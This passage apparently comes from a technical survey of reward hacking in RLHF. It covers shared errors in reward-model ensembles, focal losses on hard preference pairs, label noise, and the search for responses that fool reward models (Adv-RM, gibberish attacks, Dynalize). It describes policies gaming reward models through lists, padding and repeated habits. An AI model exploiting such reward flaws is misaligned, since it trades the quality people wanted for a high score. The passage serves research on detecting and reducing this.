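A tiny shared error can produce a change of this size. Suppose the reward models give every list b extra points and otherwise score lists like other answers. A policy that fully optimises this reward under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/λ). Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, so b/λ must be 2.44. The dialogue run used λ = 0.05, so an error of 0.12 points would be enough. By comparison, picking the best of 32 answers instead of a random one raised the score on these models by about 1.6 points. PPO does not optimise perfectly, so the real error may have been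 larger, but it could still be too small to notice in an accuracy test.

### Why the members extrapolate alike

Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training data contain examples of both, but they tend to underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

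For example, suppose that longer summaries are slightly better in the labelled data, and that five reward models learn to give each extra word 0.09, 0.095, 0.10, 0.105 and 0.11 points. A summary with 20 extra words gets between 1.8 and 2.2 points, and one with 100 extra words gets between 9 and 11. The spread is five times as wide for the longer summary, but its lowest score is still far above the shorter one's highest. A policy trained on the minimum score would therefore keep adding words, even if readers stop wanting them after the first 30. Subtracting half the variance from the mean score, the setting that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n, would still reward adding words until the summary had 2,000 extra.

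This explains the length and the copying, because the preference data leaned slightly towards both. It does not explain the lists as easily. The models may have acquired a bias towards lists in pretraining, or they may have rewarded some other feature that lists tend to have. The experiment does not show which.

### What more members can and cannot remove

The theorem about ensemble size in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also separates the errors that an ensemble removes from the ones it leaves. It assumes that each training run draws a reward model independently from a distribution whose average is r̄. When a policy is optimised for the average of n such models under a KL penalty, its true reward approaches that of the policy optimised for r̄ as n grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

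The policy optimised for r̄ is the best achievable one only if r̄ equals the true reward. If all the reward models share a bias, r̄ has it too, and adding members only brings the policy closer to the one the biased reward would produce.

The proof first shows that averaging n independent models divides their mean squared distance from r̄ by n. It then shows that the optimal policies for two reward functions differ in true reward by at most a constant times the distance between the functions. That constant can be enormous when the KL penalty is weak, so the theorem gives the rate of improvement but no practical estimate of how many members are enough.

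A worked example shows how the shared part comes to dominate. Suppose that every reward model overrates lists by 0.5 points, and that each model's score for a list also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The root-mean-square error of the average score is then

√(0.5² + 1²/n).

One model has an error of 1.12 and five models have an error of 0.67, but no number of models can bring it below 0.5. The shared bias accounts for 20% of the mean squared error with one model and 56% with five.

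The same arithmetic explains why pretraining seeds matter. Suppose that half of the variance of the independent error comes from pretraining and half from fine-tuning. If all the members start from one pretrained model, they share the pretraining half too, and averaging no longer reduces it:

| Members | Error with different pretraining seeds | Error with one pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
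| 5 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.87 |

In this example, five members with different pretraining seeds are better than any number of members with the same one.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nobody can recover the size of the members' shared error from their scores alone. If five reward models all give a list 3.0 points, the list may deserve 3.0, or it may deserve 2.5 and all five scores are 0.5 too high. The models' scores and disagreement are identical in the two cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a fresh human label or an answer that someone can check.

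Their analysis also gives a way to count how much independent information an ensemble contains. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. In a test with real evaluator models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against the scores of another model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

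Another test used grade-school mathematics problems, which have answers that can be checked exactly. Given 32 attempted solutions to each problem, five evaluators together picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did. Neither taking the minimum score nor penalising disagreement was reliably better than taking the mean. The model writing the solutions was so weak that only 41% of the problems had a correct attempt to pick, which left little room for these ways of combining scores to differ.

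### Members from different model families

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. A cheaper way to vary the pretraining is to build each reward model on an existing language model from a different developer. The choice of base model affects what a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They scored every item in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest.

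To see how long such differences last, they trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others. The members of an ensemble built on a single base would therefore all share the same leaning, while an ensemble built on several bases would average different leanings.

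Mixing model families in an ensemble removes only the errors that the families don't share, and they share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

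Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the benefit of mixing model families. They had 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true, and used a simple linear classifier to read each judgement from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

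The reason is that correlation accounts for only part of the overlap. If two judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two judges each wrongly accept 20% and their errors are independent, both are wrong together 4% of the time. More diversity can lower that rate only if their errors are negatively correlated. A correlation of 0.36 raises the rate to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. If the judge from the other family wrongly accepts 26% instead of 20%, the benefit of the lower correlation disappears.

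Judging whether statements are true is a different task from scoring responses, so these figures may not apply to reward models. The experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* is closer to actual training. In that experiment, averaging evaluators from four developers did not prevent a late collapse. However, one of the evaluators was the model being trained, so they were not fully independent of the policy.

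### Why the simulated test gave a better result

The two ensemble experiments from 2023 differed in several ways that could account for their different conclusions:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | A gold reward model, with or without random label flips | People |
| Source of labelled responses | The policy's own starting model | Mostly other models |
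| Differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 samples | 64 samples |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps in the main runs | 20,000 steps |
| Judge of the final policy | The gold model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same labels, and a prompted language model |

The more optimistic result came from the less diverse ensembles, so a lack of diversity can't explain the difference. The amount of best-of-n sampling can't explain it either, because the simulated test used much more.

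The labels are a more likely cause, since averaging removes most of the effect of random flips but not of people's consistent mistakes. The simulated reward models were also trained on responses from the model that later became the policy, so at the start of optimisation they scored text similar to their training data. In the dialogue task, the labelled answers came from a 52-billion-parameter model, but the policy was a different, much smaller model.

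The length of training may matter too. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence during each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at its KL divergence from the initial policy, so its score may understate how much reward hacking is possible.

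The choice of judge affects which failures are detected, since a judge that shares the reward models' errors will miss them. In the human-labelled experiment, the team used two judges to compare pairs of responses: the larger T5 model and PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on the preference data. PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. PaLM 2 still rated the ensembles above single reward models on both summaries and dialogue, so the improvement was not just an effect of the T5 judge and the reward models sharing training data.

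The simulated test can measure exactly how much an ensemble reduces the effects of random seeds and random label errors. The human-labelled experiment shows that ensemble members share some tendencies that the labels do not support, but without human ratings of the final policies it cannot show how much those tendencies lower quality.

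## Giving hard preference pairs more weight: InternLM2's loss and the evidence on close pairs

Ensembles don't correct errors that all their members share. Another remedy is to train a single reward model with more weight on hard preference pairs, on the theory that the model has most to learn where it is currently failing.

The ordinary loss already gives hard pairs more weight, since each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. But easy pairs can still outweigh hard ones if there are many more of them. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 80 have P = 0.9, ten have P = 0.6 and ten have P = 0.3. The 80 easy pairs supply 42% of the total push, although the model already ranks them all correctly.

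### InternLM2's focal ranking loss

The developers of InternLM2, a family of open language models from 2024, trained their reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, which ranged from poetry to computer code. They wanted to keep it from overfitting to the many easy pairs, so they adapted focal loss, a technique from image recognition that shrinks the loss on examples a network already gets right. Their loss for a pair is

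loss = −(1 − 2·max(0, P − 0.5))^γ · log P, with γ = 2.

The factor in front of log P is the difficulty coefficient. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, P is below 0.5, so the maximum is zero and the coefficient is 1, which leaves the ordinary loss. When the model ranks the pair correctly, the coefficient is 4(1 − P)², which falls from 1 at a tie towards 0 as P approaches 1. Misranked pairs therefore gain relative weight because the loss on correctly ranked pairs shrinks, while their own loss stays the same.

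| P | Difficulty coefficient | Ordinary loss | InternLM2's loss | Ordinary push | InternLM2's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.511 | 0.327 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last two columns give the slope of each loss with respect to the gap between the two scores, which is what actually moves the network. At P = 0.6 InternLM2's loss is smaller than the ordinary one but its push is larger. Raising P lowers both −log P and the coefficient, so the loss falls more steeply. For a correctly ranked pair the push works out as

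4(1 − P)² · [(1 − P) − 2P log P].

The push is 1.19 just above a tie and 0.5 just below it. The strongest push falls on pairs that the model barely ranks correctly, not on the ones it gets badly wrong. In the example with 100 pairs, the easy pairs' share of the total push drops from 42% to 6%, and the share of the ten pairs at P = 0.6 rises from 21% to 45%.

InternLM2's developers also added a small penalty that keeps every score between −5 and 5, to avoid retuning PPO for each new reward model. The penalty is lowest at a score of zero, so it also gives separately trained reward models roughly the same zero point, though its pull is weak near zero.

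### Benchmark tests of the loss

InternLM2's final policy also benefited from several rounds of corrections to its reward model, so its quality is no guide to what the loss contributed. A cleaner test comes from another developer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on the same preference data with eight different losses. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of labelled comparisons:

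| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Standard focal loss | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| InternLM2's version | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |

Both focal losses did slightly better on reasoning and on the harder chat comparisons, but lost more than that on ordinary chat. These differences are too small to show that focal weighting does harm. First and third place are only 0.4 points apart, and changing the random seed alone could move accuracy that much in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. The test does make a large benefit unlikely, at least on data like these.

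Cleaning the data made more difference than changing the loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the same base model scored 92.6 when trained on their full collection of 378,000 pairs, 93.8 when trained on a selection of about 80,000, and 96.3 after they used several language models to cut that selection to 66,000. They caution that such high scores may partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark. They report only benchmark accuracy for the comparison of losses, which does not show whether a policy could exploit one of these reward models more easily than another.

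A more recent paper, *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), also trains its reward model with a focal loss, using exponents between 0.5 and 0.9. *AdaJudge* tests a new way of reading a score out of the network, comparing it with simpler versions built on the same base and trained with the same focal loss. It reports 71.1% accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench for its best model, against 67.3% for the simpler versions. This gain comes from the architecture, so the experiment does not show whether the focal loss helps. Here too, benchmark accuracy was the only measure.

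RM-Bench includes comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On these, every reward model that Miao and colleagues trained was right less than 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A focal loss can only amplify what the training labels contain, so it will not correct this weakness if few training pairs set a plain correct answer against an elaborate wrong one.

### Hard pairs with doubtful labels

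A preference pair may be hard because it contains something the reward model hasn't learned yet, because the two responses are about equally good, or because the labeller picked the worse one. Extra weight is useful only in the first case, and the other two are common.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite an agreement rate of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, below the 72.6% among InstructGPT's labellers. If two people independently pick the better response with probability q, they agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time. Under this simple model, about 16% of labels are wrong at 72.6% agreement and about 25% at 63%. Real mistakes cluster on close pairs, so some labels are almost certainly right and others are little better than chance.

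The amount of noise also differs greatly between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error detector over five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are rough because such a detector cannot distinguish a wrong label from a surprising but correct one. Still, a loss that is harmless on PKU-SafeRLHF could seriously harm a reward model trained on SHP.

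Wang and colleagues looked at what such pairs do to a reward model. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged the ten leads that the labelled winner had over the loser. For about 25% of the training pairs the average was negative. Even after training on those very labels, the ten models together preferred the other response. Three of their examples show what the two losses would do, if we treat the average lead as the lead in a single model:

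| User's request | Labelled winner | Labelled loser | Average lead | Ordinary push | InternLM2's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | "That's a tough one" | A paragraph of practical advice | −5.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Help with a running routine | A question about what kind of running | A question about what kind of programme | 0.003 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

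The first pair is almost certainly mislabeled, and both losses give it nearly the largest weight the ordinary loss allows. The second pair is about evenly matched, and InternLM2's loss gives it more than twice the weight that the ordinary loss does.

The team then sorted the training pairs by average lead, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Only the other six tenths were useful for training. By this measure, the hardest 40% of the dataset had little or no training value with its original labels, but flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful too.

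The same experiment gives some support to the InternLM2 developers' concern about overfitting to easy pairs. Training on the tenth of pairs in which the preferred response had the largest lead did not produce the best reward model. The training loss quickly fell to zero, and the model picked up superficial patterns. Wang and colleagues clearly improved the results on this tenth by softening the labels, so that greater confidence no longer always lowered the loss. Softening the labels addresses overconfidence on easy pairs without giving doubtful pairs more weight.

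Wrong labels also do the most damage on hard pairs, where a focal loss is supposed to help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on randomly corrupted labels lost more accuracy on reasoning and hard chat comparisons than on safety, where accuracy stayed high under fairly heavy noise. In simulations with known reward functions, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that ambiguous or inconsistent comparisons lead to worse decisions, and suggests filtering them out.

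### What InternLM2's loss does when people disagree

The shape of InternLM2's loss causes a further problem on close pairs, even if no labeller makes a mistake. Suppose that many people compare responses A and B, and that a share of them prefer A. The ordinary loss is lowest when the reward model's probability for A equals that share. InternLM2's loss is lowest somewhere else, and the formula above gives the value:

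| Share of people who prefer A | Best P for A under the ordinary loss | Best P for A under InternLM2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% or 39% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |

When preferences between two responses are evenly split, the loss is lower if the reward model scores either one higher than if it scores them equally. When preferences are clear, the reward model ends up underconfident. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe InternLM2's version as a loss that discourages predictions close to a tie, which is good only if true ties are rare.

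Datasets rarely contain many labels for one pair, but the same arithmetic applies to a feature that recurs across many pairs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, for example, lists were about as common in losing responses as in winning ones. If the reward model otherwise scores the responses equally, the ordinary loss gives lists no advantage. InternLM2's loss is lowest when a list raises or lowers the score by 0.44 points, more than three times the error that could have produced the excess of lists in that experiment. But a network fits thousands of features at once, and nobody has measured how much of this distortion remains in a full-sized reward model.

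### The study of small-margin preferences

The most detailed recent study of close pairs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the ordinary preference loss directly to the policy. Instead of a reward model's score, DPO uses a multiple of the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard pair as one with a small gap between the ratings of its two responses. The pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models rated every response. About half of the pairs have a gap of less than one point. The team divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 pairs from each group. They tested the copies on AlpacaEval 2, in which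 a language model compares each copy's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

Training on the pairs with the largest gaps gave the best policy, and results got worse as the gap narrowed. Close pairs also slowed training and left the policy worse at separating preferred responses from rejected ones. One suspected cause is likelihood displacement. When two responses are very similar, DPO can make both less probable, including the preferred one.

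Pang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should throw close pairs away. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains with DPO on all but the closest 7,387. On those, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains the policy to imitate the preferred response and ignores the other one. These are their results for the Llama model, next to those for SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that discards the hard pairs:

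| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench and worst on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. With a Mistral model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.14% to 7.67% and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

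The gain depends heavily on the cut-off between easy and hard pairs. When the team moved more pairs into the second stage by raising the cut-off from a gap of 0.5 to 1 and then 1.5, the length-adjusted win rate dropped to 6.48% and 3.80%, well below plain DPO. The win rate was 7.05% when they measured difficulty by a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings, and 8.72% when they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest to imitate errors in the ratings. So close pairs can be useful, but here they helped only as a small group chosen with a good measure of difficulty.

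### How far results from DPO apply to reward models

Likelihood displacement concerns the probabilities that a policy gives to whole responses. A reward model only scores responses, so this cause of failure has no direct equivalent in reward-model training. Close pairs might therefore do less harm to a reward model than to a DPO policy.

MixDPO's remedy of supervised fine-tuning on close pairs does not carry over to reward models either. It treats the winner as an example of a good answer and drops the comparison, but a reward model learns only from comparisons. If anything, MixDPO's success is a reason to doubt that a reward model can learn much from the label on a close pair, since the method works by ignoring which response lost.

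Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tested difficulty weighting in DPO. In *FocalPO*, they multiplied the DPO loss by 1 − P, which gives more weight to misranked pairs, and got worse policies than with plain DPO. Multiplying it instead by P^0.05, which gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, produced better policies than plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for a Llama model and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a Mistral model.

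However, the two weightings differed in strength as well as direction. With an exponent of 0.05, a pair with P = 0.3 still keeps 94% of its loss, and a gain of six points from such a slight change suggests that the results are sensitive to details of the training. Liu, Yu and colleagues also had a reason specific to DPO for reducing the weight on misranked pairs. Earlier work had found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the policy ranks wrongly at the start, so weight on those pairs was largely wasted. The quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs that ten reward models still misranked after training is a different case, because many of those labels were wrong and a reward model should not learn them.

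For reward models, the case against giving hard pairs extra weight rests mainly on the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained reward models on pairs of different difficulty, and on *Skywork-Reward*, where extra weight made little difference. The DPO studies also provide evidence against it, but partly for reasons specific to DPO. None of these works trains policies against two reward models that differ only in their focal weighting, the test that would settle whether the method reduces overoptimisation.

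### Telling an informative pair from a mislabelled one

Both kinds of hard pair have a low P, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond a single reward model's loss.

One option is to filter pairs with an earlier reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues wanted to improve their reward model's accuracy on safety by adding pairs built around deliberately tricky prompts. When they added all of these pairs, general accuracy fell by more than safety accuracy rose. They then kept only the tricky pairs that an earlier version of the model had ranked correctly, and safety accuracy rose with almost no loss elsewhere. This is the reverse of giving hard pairs more weight. It removes most labelling errors, but it also removes every pair that could have corrected the model's mistakes.

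Combining several models is less drastic, because it measures how strongly they contradict a label. Wang and colleagues checked their ten-model average on held-out pairs, in groups of 500, by asking GPT-4 which response was better. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels where the labelled winner's average lead was largest, 54.4% where it was near zero and 16.4% where it was most negative. This is good evidence that most labels in the last group were wrong, but GPT-4 still agreed with about 80 of the 500. Hard-pair weighting is meant to learn from such pairs, and a rule that flips every label the models contradict would mislabel them.

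The ten models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many biases. If all of them overrate long answers, they will score a long answer above a short one even when the label correctly favours the short one, and the pair will look mislabelled. GPT-4 may also overrate long answers, in which case the check would miss the error.

Pan and colleagues look for inconsistency by comparing each example with others of similar meaning. Their training method matches labels to the reward model's predictions across similar examples and leaves out a set share of the examples that fit worst. For policies trained directly on preferences, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could easily be reversed by a small change to the policy. Flipped labels were more common among these pairs, and the method improved accuracy both when the flips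 were random and when they favoured shorter responses. Both approaches risk discarding correct labels on unusual prompts, which may have no similar examples to support them.

Near-ties are easier to identify, because labellers can report them. The preference dataset used in *AdaJudge* records how strong each preference was, and Miao and colleagues multiply their focal loss by a factor that grows with that strength. A pair then gets the most weight when the labeller reported a clear preference that the reward model failed to predict. People use rating scales inconsistently, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) proposes asking labellers the simpler question of which of two preferences is stronger. The answers give each pair its own margin without numerical scores.

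A strong preference can still be a mistake, and the most direct way to check is to ask a second labeller. Suppose that 16% of labels are wrong, that the reward model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, and that these errors are independent. The model will then disagree with the label on about 30% of pairs, and the label will be wrong in 43% of those cases. Giving all of these pairs extra weight would therefore amplify nearly as many wrong labels as correct ones. If a second, equally reliable labeller agrees with the first label, the chance that it is right rises from 57% to 87%, and if the second labeller disagrees, it falls to 20%.

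The developer needs second labels only for the disputed 30%. The calculation is too optimistic for close pairs, where people are less reliable, and for biases that labellers share, because a second person may repeat the first one's mistake. When a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and code tasks, the developer avoids both problems and can safely give a misranked pair more weight.

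## Searching for responses that fool the reward model, and training on them

Reweighting or relabelling pairs can correct a reward model only on the kinds of response in the dataset. The policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained ended up producing text unlike anything in their preference data, so no existing pair could have trained the reward model to score it properly. A developer can search for such responses before training the policy, or watch for them as they appear.

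### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search by reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target and a second one for comparison. Both sets of scores are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack policy, which starts as a copy of an ordinary language model, writes a response y to a prompt x and receives the reward

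R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's. It gets this reward only if R₁ is higher than the target's average score for the starting model's answers to that prompt. Any response below that threshold earns less than every response above it. The team tried values of λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts far more than a high one from the target. With λ = 10 and a threshold of zero, three responses might compare as follows:

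| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Bad answer that fools only the target | 0.5 | −3.0 | 30.5 |
| Bad answer that fools both models | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18.0 |

After training the attack policy, the team keep the responses that pass the threshold and have an attack reward at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each one becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response is an answer from the starting model that the target scores above average, and no person labels the pair. The team add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

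In a test with a gold model, an attack counted as a success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every held-out prompt. A policy trained for too long against the target succeeded on about 1%, because most of its answers were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

### What disagreement contributes

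Coste and colleagues used disagreement between reward models as a penalty during policy training. Bukharin and colleagues argue that disagreement is better suited to finding bad examples. The correlation between their disagreement measure and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attack policy's responses. Extreme disagreement is good evidence of a bad response, but a penalty also applies to the mild disagreement on ordinary responses, which is mostly noise. This may be one reason penalised ensembles did poorly in later tests.

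Because the search relies on disagreement, it also misses errors the two models share. Training even steers the attack policy away from these errors, because exploiting one gets a lower reward than writing an ordinary good answer (last row of the table). If both models had picked up a bias towards lists, for example, it would remain after any number of rounds.

The search also covers only text that a language model would normally write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction and found meaningless strings that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

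### Longer training at three times the cost

With human preference data and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy peaked after about 80 steps of reinforcement learning. With the adversarially trained reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps, as judged by other models. In the gold-model test, adversarial training improved the best policy only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality held up after the peak. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would hardly have shown the difference.

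An ordinary run took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds another 224 hours to train a new attack policy and reward model, so a run with two rounds takes 672. Searching for more examples would not necessarily help, since adding many more than 1,000 made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. A baseline that augments the data with responses written for other prompts needs much less compute and also did well, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

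In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) find responses that the reward model misjudges without using reinforcement learning to train an attack policy. To find good responses that it underrates, they use a policy that writes good responses and, at each step, choose one of the policy's likeliest next words that lowers the reward model's score. To find bad responses that it overrates, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and choose likely words that raise the score. The resulting pairs enlarged the dataset by 10%. After retraining, the reward model was, on average, less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspellings. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

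### How these pairs differ from close and mislabelled ones

A discovered failure and a mislabelled pair look the same in the training loss, because the reward model scores the labelled loser higher in both. But the search selected the discovered failure for being bad, so its label should be right even when the reward model scores it much higher than the other response. The two responses should also be far apart in quality, unlike those in a close pair.

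Pathmanathan and Huang start their search from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which a focal loss gives almost no weight. A reward model can rank a pair correctly with great confidence and still fail on a slightly altered version, so giving more weight to existing hard pairs would not find these errors.

The label is still only as reliable as the evidence that the attack response is worse. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked two large public reward models, people did not judge the attack response to be worse in 17% of cases for one model and 21% for the other. If the same were true of training pairs, up to about a fifth of them would have doubtful labels.

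### Dynalize: penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for failures in the policy's own training outputs. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits in the ones that scored above average for their prompt. It can add one penalty at a time, such as a penalty for asking several questions in one reply, and must find examples under at least two prompts. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every response against the current penalties, and the policy receives

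reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered).

A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses trigger it any longer.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the test was MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The creative writing reward model had learned from people's choices between stories, and a language model graded new stories out of 100.

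| Task | Training signal | Best test score | Test score at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but the repetition is a fault, and a reward model that scores each response separately cannot detect it. Language models can detect it when they read many responses together.

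Dynalize can only react to habits that have already spread. If a habit appears in 10% of responses, a sample of 32 (two from each of 16 prompts) has an 84% chance of showing it under at least two prompts. If it appears in 1%, the chance is 4%. A rare but serious failure could therefore go unpenalised for a long time. Checking for penalties also adds to the compute needed for training, because the judge has to read all 512 responses at every step, or about 102,000 over the whole run.

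### Retraining the reward model on the failures found

Dynalize produces a list of bad habits and thousands of examples, which a developer could use to try to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompt that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out pairs (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising.

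Most of the penalties Dynalize wrote in this run were new, including one for curt sign-offs such as "Night." Many of the original penalties had concerned padding, so the retrained model may have learned to overrate brevity. Some old habits also came back, including stacked questions and repeating the user's words.

How the team built the pairs may have contributed to this. They chose the preferred replies partly by the old reward model's scores, which would preserve any of its errors that were not on the list. They also collected no new human labels on the policy's outputs, so the experiment does not show that a retrained reward model will always fail in this way.

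The problem extends beyond Dynalize. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to a reward model's score. The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The team prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a fix has removed a bias or moved the policy to another one, even if the true rewards are known. Distinguishing the two requires responses from a policy optimised after the fix, and measurements of biases other than the one corrected. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to establish that a fix had worked.

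*RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six likely ways to exploit a reward model from just 50 response pairs, and fine-tuning on them improves results on fixed tests of bias. Such results are the evidence usually available, but the retrained counselling model shows why these tests are not enough.

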